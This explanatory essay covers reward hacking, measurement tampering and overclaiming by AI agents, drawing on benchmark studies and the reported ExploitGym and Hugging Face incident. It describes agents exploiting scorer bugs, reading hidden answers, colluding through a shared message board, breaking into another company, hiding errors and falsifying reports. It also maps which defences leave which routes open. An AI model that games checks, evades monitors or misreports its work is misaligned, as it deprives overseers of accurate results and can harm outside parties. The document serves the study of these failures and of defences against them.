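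Many questions can depend on one event. If 50 questions ask whether a party will win each of 50 districts, a late scandal can decide most of them. For groups of m questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 questions are worth only about 39. Ye and colleagues took account of this by calculating their margins of error from 230 events, although they had 797 forecasts. Correlation also distorts training, since a model that guessed one election correctly by luck gets rewarded 50 times for it.

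Some of the most useful questions resolve too late to be used in training. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast included the caveat that this may be impossible to measure, because the country doesn't routinely track colds. Developers can train on questions that resolve within weeks, but good results on those don't show that a model can forecast 14 years ahead.

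A model can exploit even a proper score when it chooses what to predict. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model to name an answer and state its confidence. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned little. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

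### When a forecast can change the event

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the probability p that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money, making the true chance of failure 0.3 + 0.5p. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.6, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1.0 raises the chance of failure to 0.8 and has an expected penalty of 0.20. The score therefore favors a forecast that is wrong and also makes the bank more likely to fail. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that strictly proper scores can reward this kind of manipulation.

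Training a model on past questions can't directly reward it for influencing events, because no forecast can change a past event. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) argues that the model might still try to influence events once people use its forecasts. One proposed remedy is to ask for forecasts conditional on how people react, such as the chance that a bank fails if customers withdraw a tenth of their deposits. Both the risk and the remedy come from theoretical work, which doesn't document a trained forecaster changing a real event.

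But the conditions for it are beginning to appear. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor says some companies and government agencies have already built Mantic's AI into their work. The Hindustan Times reports that another forecasting company, FutureSearch, bets on its AI's predictions with a portfolio that started at $100,000. Trading adds a different incentive, because a bet pays when the event turns out a particular way, no matter how accurate the forecast was.

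A suspected case of tampering from April 2026 shows what that incentive might lead to, though there is no sign that AI was involved. Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 6 and 15, the sensor's readings jumped by several degrees within minutes. Fanatik's *Schema incredibilă prin care a măsluit un pariu pe meteo*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that one account won about $14,000 on a stake of less than $30, and another won $21,000 on $119. *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Allyn, 2026) reports that the French weather service filed a complaint and police began investigating. If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the recorded temperature without changing the weather, much like the agent that typed "success" into the backup log.

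## Agents that read or alter the scorer

Somebody would have had to go to the airport to heat the temperature sensor in Paris. A coding agent is usually much closer to its scorer. The tests may be in a folder next to its work and the expected answers in another folder, and the agent may be able to read or change both.

Researchers have measured how often agents read or alter the scorer, and the rates range from under 1% to more than 75%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up their tests and what they counted.

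### Three routes to an unearned pass

Agents have three ways to pass a task without doing it, and each needs a different kind of access. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples from a check of agents' work on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

An agent needs no special access to satisfy an incomplete test, because it only has to submit something that passes. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that crashed while cleaning up its memory. In three attempts, the agent made the program quit before it reached the faulty step, and the test still passed.

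An agent can read hidden answers only if it has access to them or to something that reveals them. In three attempts at a security repair, the agent restored the corrected file from the project's saved history. In two attempts at a graphics task, the agent took apart a finished reference program left on the machine.

An agent needs write access to change the scorer or its inputs. It might edit a test, overwrite the recorded score or alter a log that the scorer reads. Only this route is tampering, because the other two don't change the measurement.

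*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, similarly distinguishes gaming a training signal from breaking the constraints of the environment. A developer can accidentally give an agent a way to read or alter the scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against treating file access as a minor setup change when its main effect is to expose an answer key.

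### Planting shortcuts in a file system

It is hard to count shortcuts that nobody knows about, so Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted their own. They started with text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, and gave the agent a mock file system alongside the game. Some files contain shortcuts, and every command passes through a program that knows where they are. For each shortcut, the program computes

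h(o, a) = 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses the shortcut, and 0 otherwise.

No judge has to interpret what the agent did. The researchers planted four kinds of shortcut:

- a file that contains the solution
- the game's source code, with a bug that the agent can exploit (in Wordle, the game accepts a shorter word and fills in the missing letters correctly)
- in two-player games, a file with the opponent's private instructions
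- in two-player games, a file whose text the game adds to what the opponent reads

An agent can exploit a bug that leaves a check incomplete, or read hidden information in the solution file and the opponent's instructions. It can also write to the opponent's file, which changes the opponent's input but not the scorer's. None of these shortcuts lets an agent rewrite its own score, so the benchmark provides little evidence about that kind of tampering.

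Twelve models played series of three games, and a series counted as hacked if the agent used a shortcut in any of them. The table gives the share of hacked series for five of the models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Solution file | Bug | Read opponent's prompt | Edit opponent's prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
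| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

A model's rank depends on which shortcuts are available. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs the least but edited its opponent's prompt far more often than any other model. The samples are also small. Each model played 25 series, five in each of five buggy games, so Gemini's 8% is two series and GPT-5.4's 28% is seven.

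Agents seem more likely to take a shortcut when the task is hard and the shortcut is easy to find. In separate experiments with five models, Roth and colleagues made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and most models hacked more. Making the shortcut harder to find had the opposite effect.

All five models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacking, but the rate did not fall to zero. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked somewhat less when told this.

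In another test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. They often took several games to find the solution file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues take this as evidence of deliberate exploitation. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but an agent that believed the file was fair to use would also keep opening it. The standard Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files, and the program flags even an agent that opens the file out of curiosity. As with the storage agents whose first scripts always failed, the count alone doesn't establish a motive. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, because some acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

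### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut can also be in the data that the agent analyzes. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three small machine-learning tasks with such a shortcut. Each agent received training rows, public test rows and a read-only program that scored its predictions on the public rows. It could not see a further set of rows that lacked the shortcut.

In one task, rows come in groups that share a source, such as a user or a device. The value to predict for a row from source e is

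y = β·x + b_e + noise

where x holds the row's 50 measurements, β their weights, and b_e an offset that belongs to that source alone. Suppose the sources are machines, the value is electricity use, and machine 17 always uses 40 units more than its measurements suggest. An agent can look up machine 17 in the training rows and add the 40. This works on the public test, which contains the same machines, but fails on the hidden rows, which contain new ones.

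In another task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer, so the agent can copy that answer. In the last task, every answer is chosen at random with even odds, so no legitimate method can reliably beat 50%, and any higher score must come from fitting the public answers.

Two language-model judges read each run's code and records, along with its scores on the public and hidden rows. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking:

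| Agent | All runs | Without a validity rule | With a validity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs had no recorded experiments. Among the runs with recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

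Without the validity rule, some of this "hacking" is hard to tell from ordinary modeling. A company that wanted forecasts for the same machines next month would want the offsets. The basic instructions are to get the lowest error on the public test, with no mention of new machines. Yet the judges' definition of reward hacking includes ordinary optimization that fits a misleading test, and they flagged 82.5% of runs on this task.

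The validity rule makes the intention much clearer by warning against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources, but it lowered the overall rate of hacks by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. Claude Sonnet's rate fell by 8.9 points, while DeepSeek's rose by 8.3, although the margins of error for DeepSeek's two rates overlap. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't reduce hacking. In a separate comparison, 56.3% of runs with these labels were hacks, compared with 55.6% without them.

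More specific bans may work better. Prasad and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on a different benchmark, where agents fine-tune a small language model. Agents cheated in none of the four runs whose prompt forbade particular acts, such as training on the test questions, and in four of the five runs without those bans. The runs also differed in length and in the model being tuned, so the evidence is only suggestive.

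In most of the hacked runs, the agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in their own notes. Agents that named the shortcut did not always treat it as illegitimate. DeepSeek presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet questioned it in 34.7% of its hacked runs but still submitted the result.

Agents hacked the coin-flip task much less, in 16.3% of runs. They often looked at the public answers there too, but the judges counted a run as a hack only if the submitted solution relied on those answers.

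Four models appear in both benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked 9.5% of the time in the games and 69.4% in BaitBench, and GPT-5.4 hacked 8.5% and 50.0% of the time. Kimi K2.5's rate was similar in both, at 19.0% and 20.8%. A model's hack rate in one environment is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

### When nobody plants a shortcut

Bhandari and colleagues improved agents' results on Terminal-Bench by letting a second model choose among four or eight proposed actions at every turn. To check whether reward hacking explained the improvement, they had a judge model examine all 2,300 passing attempts. The judge worked in its own sandbox with the tests, the reference solutions and the full record of each attempt, and it could search the files before deciding.

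It flagged 17 attempts, or 0.7%. Thirteen exploited the environment or the verifier, and four fetched an answer from outside. The rate was about the same with and without the second model, but in one case the second model steered the agent toward the benchmark's published solution because that looked like the fastest way to make progress.

The gap between 0.7% and 57.1% is smaller than it looks. For a hack to occur, a shortcut has to exist, the agent has to find it, and the agent has to use it:

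hack rate = P(exists) × P(finds it, if it exists) × P(uses it, if found)

Suppose agents use 40% of the shortcuts they find. If 10% of tasks have a shortcut and agents find 20% of those shortcuts, the hack rate is 10% × 20% × 40% = 0.8%. If a researcher plants a shortcut in every task and agents find 90% of the shortcuts, the same agents have a hack rate of 36%.

The availability of a shortcut may not fully explain how often agents take it. Bhandari and colleagues ran each Terminal-Bench task 40 times, and only three of the 40 runs on the memory task passed by quitting early. Either the agents rarely found this shortcut or they usually chose a proper repair instead.

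The researchers also counted different things. Bhandari and colleagues counted only hacks that led to a pass, while Roth and colleagues counted a three-game series if the agent opened the wrong file in at least one game. If that happened independently in 5% of games, about 14% of series would be counted. A judge can also miss a shortcut in an ordinary benchmark, whereas the file system records every use of a planted shortcut.

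Natural rates can be high as well. Roth and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. A low rate can also rise during training, because training reinforces successful cheats.

### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator treats cheating can change a result completely. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

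| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In a hypothetical case, a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, the scoring of a few attempts at long tasks can change it a great deal.

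Each treatment also makes an assumption. Counting cheats as failures, METR's usual method, assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. If models cheat more on hard tasks, as they did in the games, discarding cheats removes more of the hard tasks and makes the model look better. In METR's case, it also left no data for several informative long tasks.

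METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, since a developer that catches this would probably catch worse behavior too. METR might become more concerned if a later model cheated much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

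### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit known weaknesses in software. To prove success, an agent submits a "flag", data it should be able to get only by breaking into the target. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

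*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. The three did the investigation for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could use this service to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

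Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, change the targets or rewrite their own records. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13.

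Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than steal an answer key. OpenAI describes a broader motive, writing that the agents inferred Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. In both accounts, the agents were looking for information that would help them pass.

As far as Wijk and colleagues know, there was no transcript check, and the agents could have passed the incomplete test on the first day with the flags alone. Their belief that the scorer was stricter pushed them toward tampering instead. Similarly, a developer who blocks one way to game a scorer can make another more attractive.

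The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how its released products behave.

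### Which defenses close which route

| Defense | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping tests and answers private | Reading the files that contain them | Gaps in the tests, and answers available elsewhere |
| Making the scorer and data read-only | Changing those files | Reading them, and shortcuts in the data |
| Running the scorer on a separate machine | Reading or changing it directly | Gaps in the tests, and any connection between the machines |
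| Rechecking with new data or tests | Accepting a false pass that the new check can detect | Gaps that both checks share, and harm already done |

Keeping an incomplete test private makes its gaps harder to find in a single attempt but doesn't fix them, and repeated scoring gradually reveals what passes, as it does with hidden data. Answers can also already be public. In three attempts on Terminal-Bench, agents downloaded a newer version of the program they were meant to repair and copied its one-line fix.

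The read-only scorer in BaitBench worked as intended, but more than half of the runs still exploited the data. Write protection also covers only the files the developer thinks to protect. A protected scorer will still record a false result if someone heats the sensor it reads.

Moving the scorer to another machine is the strongest protection against reading and tampering, but the agent's work still has to reach it. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited this by putting code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's hidden tests. One remedy is to run the submitted program on one machine and compare its output with the answers on another, so that the agent's code never runs where the answers are. At OpenAI, the package service connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and gave the agents a way onto the internet. One lesson in OpenAI's report is that security controls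 must be independent of one another, so that a single failure doesn't defeat them all.

Of these defenses, only an independent recheck also catches an incomplete test, provided it covers what the original test missed. In BaitBench's two prediction tasks, the typical hacked run had an error about 1.0 higher on the hidden rows than on the public ones, compared with 0.01 for other runs. The judges saw these scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it shows that the shortcut failed on new data.

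A perfect recheck could have rejected every false pass on ExploitGym, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because rechecking only corrects the score. Developers also need to stop harmful actions while an agent is working. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On June 27, staff traced a monitoring alert to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but decided that the evaluation could continue.

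## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

An agent that can't alter the scorer can still influence what the evaluator sees. In the driver-installation example from Lang and colleagues, the agent kept an error message out of the log.

Lang and colleagues build on this example to model what an agent learns from an evaluator that sees only part of what happened. The model also applies when the evaluator is an automatic script, which checks only a few chosen files and logs.

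### How the evaluator's belief becomes a reward

In the model, the agent sees the full state of the machine, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as the lines in a log. Training works as follows:

1. The agent makes two attempts at a task.
2. The evaluator reads both logs and forms a belief about each attempt, meaning a probability for each thing that could have happened.
3. From these beliefs, the evaluator estimates each attempt's return and picks one. The bigger the difference between the estimates, the more reliably they pick the higher one.
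4. A reward model learns the returns that best explain these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize them.

With enough comparisons, step 4 recovers the evaluator's estimates, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The agent therefore learns to maximize its apparent return, the average of those estimates. Over many attempts,

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

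An agent can raise its apparent return by doing better work, but also by causing more overestimates or fewer underestimates.

### Hidden errors and unnecessary proof

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time and is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator gives 0.9 to any installation with a clean log. An agent that shows its errors gets 0.9 for each success and 0 for each failure, while an agent that hides them gets 0.9 every time, even though half its installations still fail.

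Now suppose a different installation succeeds 90% of the time but prints nothing either way, and a skeptical evaluator values the silence at 0.6. A verbose option would prove whether the installation succeeded, but it prints pages of output that waste the user's time, a loss of 0.1.

| Behavior | True return | Average overestimate | Average underestimate | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First installation, errors shown | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
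| First installation, errors hidden | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Second installation, quiet | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Second installation, verbose | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Training favors hidden errors in the first case and verbose output in the second. Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparison with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return. In deceptive inflation, the average overestimate and the apparent return are both higher than under the reference. In overjustification, the average underestimate and the true return are both lower. Verbosity lowers the agent's true return by 0.1 and raises its apparent return by 0.2.

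Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such feedback produces a truly worse policy, that policy must show at least one of these failures. It has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so by the equation above, its overestimates minus its underestimates must be larger. If its overestimates are higher, this is deceptive inflation, and if its underestimates are lower, it is overjustification.

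The theorem assumes that each state of the machine always produces the same observation, that the evaluator's beliefs don't depend on which policy is acting, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. It also applies only when the behavior lowers the true return. In the first example, the two agents have the same true return because hiding errors does no harm, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the behavior still counts as deceptive inflation. The theorem would apply if users later lost time because the error message was missing.

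### Why suspicion is not enough

Making the evaluator more suspicious can fail to solve the first problem, as Lang and colleagues' own version of the installation shows. Installing the graphics drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips, adds another 10. A CUDA failure subtracts 5 if it is visible and 6 if it is hidden. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either stopped after installing them or hid a CUDA failure.

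Let q be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. They value this log at

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 6) = 1 − 6q

The evaluator values a visible failure at −4, so an agent does better by hiding errors whenever q, the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, is below 5/6. At q = 1/2, for example, the evaluator still values the log at −2. When Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, the agents stopped hiding errors at the predicted value of q.

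Very high suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. If q is 0.9, the evaluator values stopping at −4.4, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Trying the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator can then see that it isn't hiding anything.

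In this case, trying and hiding any failure looks better than stopping, whatever the level of suspicion. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, while a success is visible and earns 11.

### When the evaluator knows the agent

The overestimate in the first installation example disappears if the evaluator knows what the agent does. If half of all installations succeed and the agent hides a share h of its failures, the chance that a clean log means success is

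0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5h) = 1 / (1 + h)

The trusting evaluator's 0.9 is correct for an agent that hides one failure in nine. As training pushes the agent toward hiding every failure, the correct value falls to 0.5. An evaluator who knew the agent was hiding every failure would credit it with 0.5, its true return. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true returns are always equal if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

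The evaluator would also have to change their belief about what a clean log shows for each version of the agent. If they value every clean log at 0.5, an agent that hides its failures averages 0.5, while one that shows them averages 0.25. To remove the incentive to hide failures, they would have to value the same clean log at 1 when it comes from the agent that shows its failures.

### The robot hand and two kinds of repair

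Researchers encountered this problem in early work on training agents from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short clips of an agent's behavior, and the method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

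The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth without a second camera. The post doesn't report how often the trick fooled people, so the case shows only that it can happen.

The other repair changes how developers interpret the feedback in training while leaving the evaluator's view the same. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the robot hand. If an evaluator gives a good rating because they believe the hand is holding the ball, training should reward grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it. This requires a model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", because nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. They suggest using large pretrained models to build such a belief model,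 but their paper is purely theoretical.

In a small test in the earlier paper, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs in four versions of the installation tasks. The agent learned the best policy in three of them, compared with none under ordinary training. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the right behavior. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no rating of that log can show how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

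### What a checking script leaves unscored

Anything a scoring script doesn't read has no effect on whether the agent passes. If the script checks only that a program is installed and starts, an agent gets the same reward whether or not it also deleted a colleague's settings, opened a folder to every user or disabled the firewall. The agent doesn't have to hide these changes from the log if the script never checks for them.

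*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on business software with scripts that check whether the requested state exists at the end, but not whether anything else has changed. In one task, the agent created two problem records when the user had asked for one, and still passed because a matching record existed. An audit of more than 5,800 attempts found that unrequested changes were rare. However, the audit covered the requests that agents sent, not the final state of the systems, and each task took place in a single session on one platform. The paper predicts that side effects will matter more in harder settings.

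One remedy is to add checks for what should stay the same. *OSGuard* (2026) does this for tasks from OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, by comparing features such as file hashes, folder permissions and existing content. If the task is to delete a user's YouTube history, an agent that also deletes the rest of the browsing history now fails, although it would pass the original test.

A developer still has to think of each check in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that criteria written before an attempt can't cover every way it could go wrong, such as an agent adding an extra item to a shopping cart. It recommends separately searching the record of each attempt for unrequested actions. This can find an unexpected purchase, but it may miss a change that a program made in the background without recording it.

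Comparing the whole disk before and after each attempt would catch many unlogged changes. But ordinary installations create caches, temporary files and log entries, so a strict comparison would fail nearly every attempt. Google found the same problem with very strict data checks. Somebody has to decide which differences are harmless, and an agent could do damage inside the areas they exempt.

Failed attempts need the same scrutiny. According to *LegacyWorld* (2026), experts in healthcare and administration pointed out that a failed run can leave lasting changes in files or records. If every failure scores 0, an agent has no reason to stop safely rather than leave a patient record half-edited.

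### Reports that claim too much

Evaluators often read the agent's closing report along with the files, and in 2026 several groups checked such reports against what had happened. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed attempts ended with a report, and in all 35 the agent said it had verified every requirement. One agent promised pixel-perfect output from a simulated game console. It had tested this by comparing frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the real design, and the grader rejected the output for not matching the reference.

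The errors also tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The agents that the coding agents modified also made false claims while working, in 13 of 33 runs that delivered a result. One said it had applied a change exactly once, but the log showed it had never done so.

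Robots controlled by current models also sometimes claim success after failing. *CodeActionBench* (2026) asked agents to judge from camera images, contact sensors and other feedback whether they had completed a physical task. In small samples, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), and two setups with Claude Opus did so in 13 of 38 (34.2%) and 11 of 41 (26.8%).

A passing test can make a false report more convincing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, a database task required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for some kinds of table. An evaluator who saw only the report and the passing tests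 could not have known that indexes were missing.

These findings fit deceptive inflation but don't show that training on partial views caused it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. On easy training tasks, agents usually do the work they report, so the reward doesn't separate finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. On hard tasks, finishing takes much more effort, but claiming to have finished doesn't. The paper doesn't test whether this mechanism causes overclaiming, though it notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Some agents may simply misjudge the state of their environment, as *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) points out for simulated robots.

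*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing two stages of one model's reinforcement learning. The researchers led some copies of the model to believe that their grader rewarded honesty, and others to believe that it rewarded task completion. At the early stage, this belief had little effect on how often the model broke a promise or falsified a log, but at the later stage the model was much more willing to do either when it believed the grader rewarded completion. This suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded, although the comparison covers only one model and two tasks.

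### What additional sensors repair

A second sensor helps when it measures something the first one misses. It also makes tampering harder, because the agent has to fool both. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of three sensors, it fools all three only 12.5% of the time. The sensors disagree 75% of the time, which reveals that something is wrong. But the sensors may share a weakness. Three are no better than one if they all read from a log that the agent can replace.

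Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied cases in which every sensor gives a false positive reading. They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Measurements | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | Shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents | Whether a short program leaves the diamond in place |
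| Generated stories | 3,825 | Three checks by an auditor, as predicted by GPT-4 | Whether an AI in the story meets its profit target |
| Text properties | 5,313 | Three features of an edited text | Whether the original text met a condition |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Whether a function is correct |

In one example, a program removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. It also replaces the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

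Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may not be. This imitates the situation of a developer who understands an agent's simple early behavior but not what it does after more training. A detector learns without the true answers for the untrusted part, then has to score real successes higher than fake ones.

The most interesting technique learns from failed tampering. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something may have interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize such cases from a language model's internal activity, hoping it would also detect cases where tampering had made every measurement positive. This worked better than simple baselines on the stories and the text properties, but not nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true answers. On the diamond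 dataset, four techniques beat the baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the classifier trained on the true answers. On function correctness, the dataset closest to real programming, none of the techniques helped much.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers planted the tampering by hand and used models that are small by today's standards. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies tampering by agents that rewrite their own software, including the code that evaluates it. Later versions inherit the altered measurement, so errors can accumulate. The paper audits the code changes agents make from one version to the next, whereas earlier benchmarks check whether an agent cheats on a given task.

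In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions with a search tool. The models also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. When the reward depended only on the final answer, use of the forbidden tool rose from less than 1% to more than 99% for all three models.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor alongside each agent and required the monitor to quote evidence for every accusation. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the record, and another model judged whether it supported the accusation. The agent lost reward for each confirmed accusation. Use of the forbidden tool fell to about 0%, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. Monitors that didn't learn were less reliable. With one of them, the largest agent still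 used the tool 37% of the time, and the two smaller agents nearly always used it.

"Deception" is a strong word for much of this behavior, since the agents passed off forbidden answers as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of cases. Li and colleagues also write that training on outcomes drove deception to nearly 100% in every setting, but in their role-playing test the largest model's rate fell from 69% to 31%. The monitor can find only what the record contains, so more readings of the same kind don't help to detect a change that wasn't logged.

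### What a later check repairs

Some damage can't be detected at the end of an attempt because it hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent disables a nightly cleanup job that interferes with installing a new program. The machine has 30 GB free and gains 2 GB of temporary files a day, so the disk fills after 15 days. A test script that starts the program passes on days 1 and 10 but fails on day 16.

Waiting would reveal the problem, but it delays the reward and keeps a machine occupied for each attempt. If other people or agents change the same machine in the meantime, the developer also has to work out who caused the failure. For scheduled jobs, the developer can shorten the wait by copying the machine, moving the copy's clock forward and running three weeks of jobs in an hour. This catches a disk that fills up with temporary files, but not a missing setting that matters only when a new employee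 joins.

A later check also has to test the right thing. GitLab's failed backups remained undetected as time passed because nobody was regularly testing whether they could be restored.

### What hindsight repairs

People who rate an agent's advice have a similar problem, because they have to predict how the advice will turn out. Unlike the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model, who doesn't know what the agent did, they may have read every word the agent wrote and still be wrong about the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate advice after learning its outcome.
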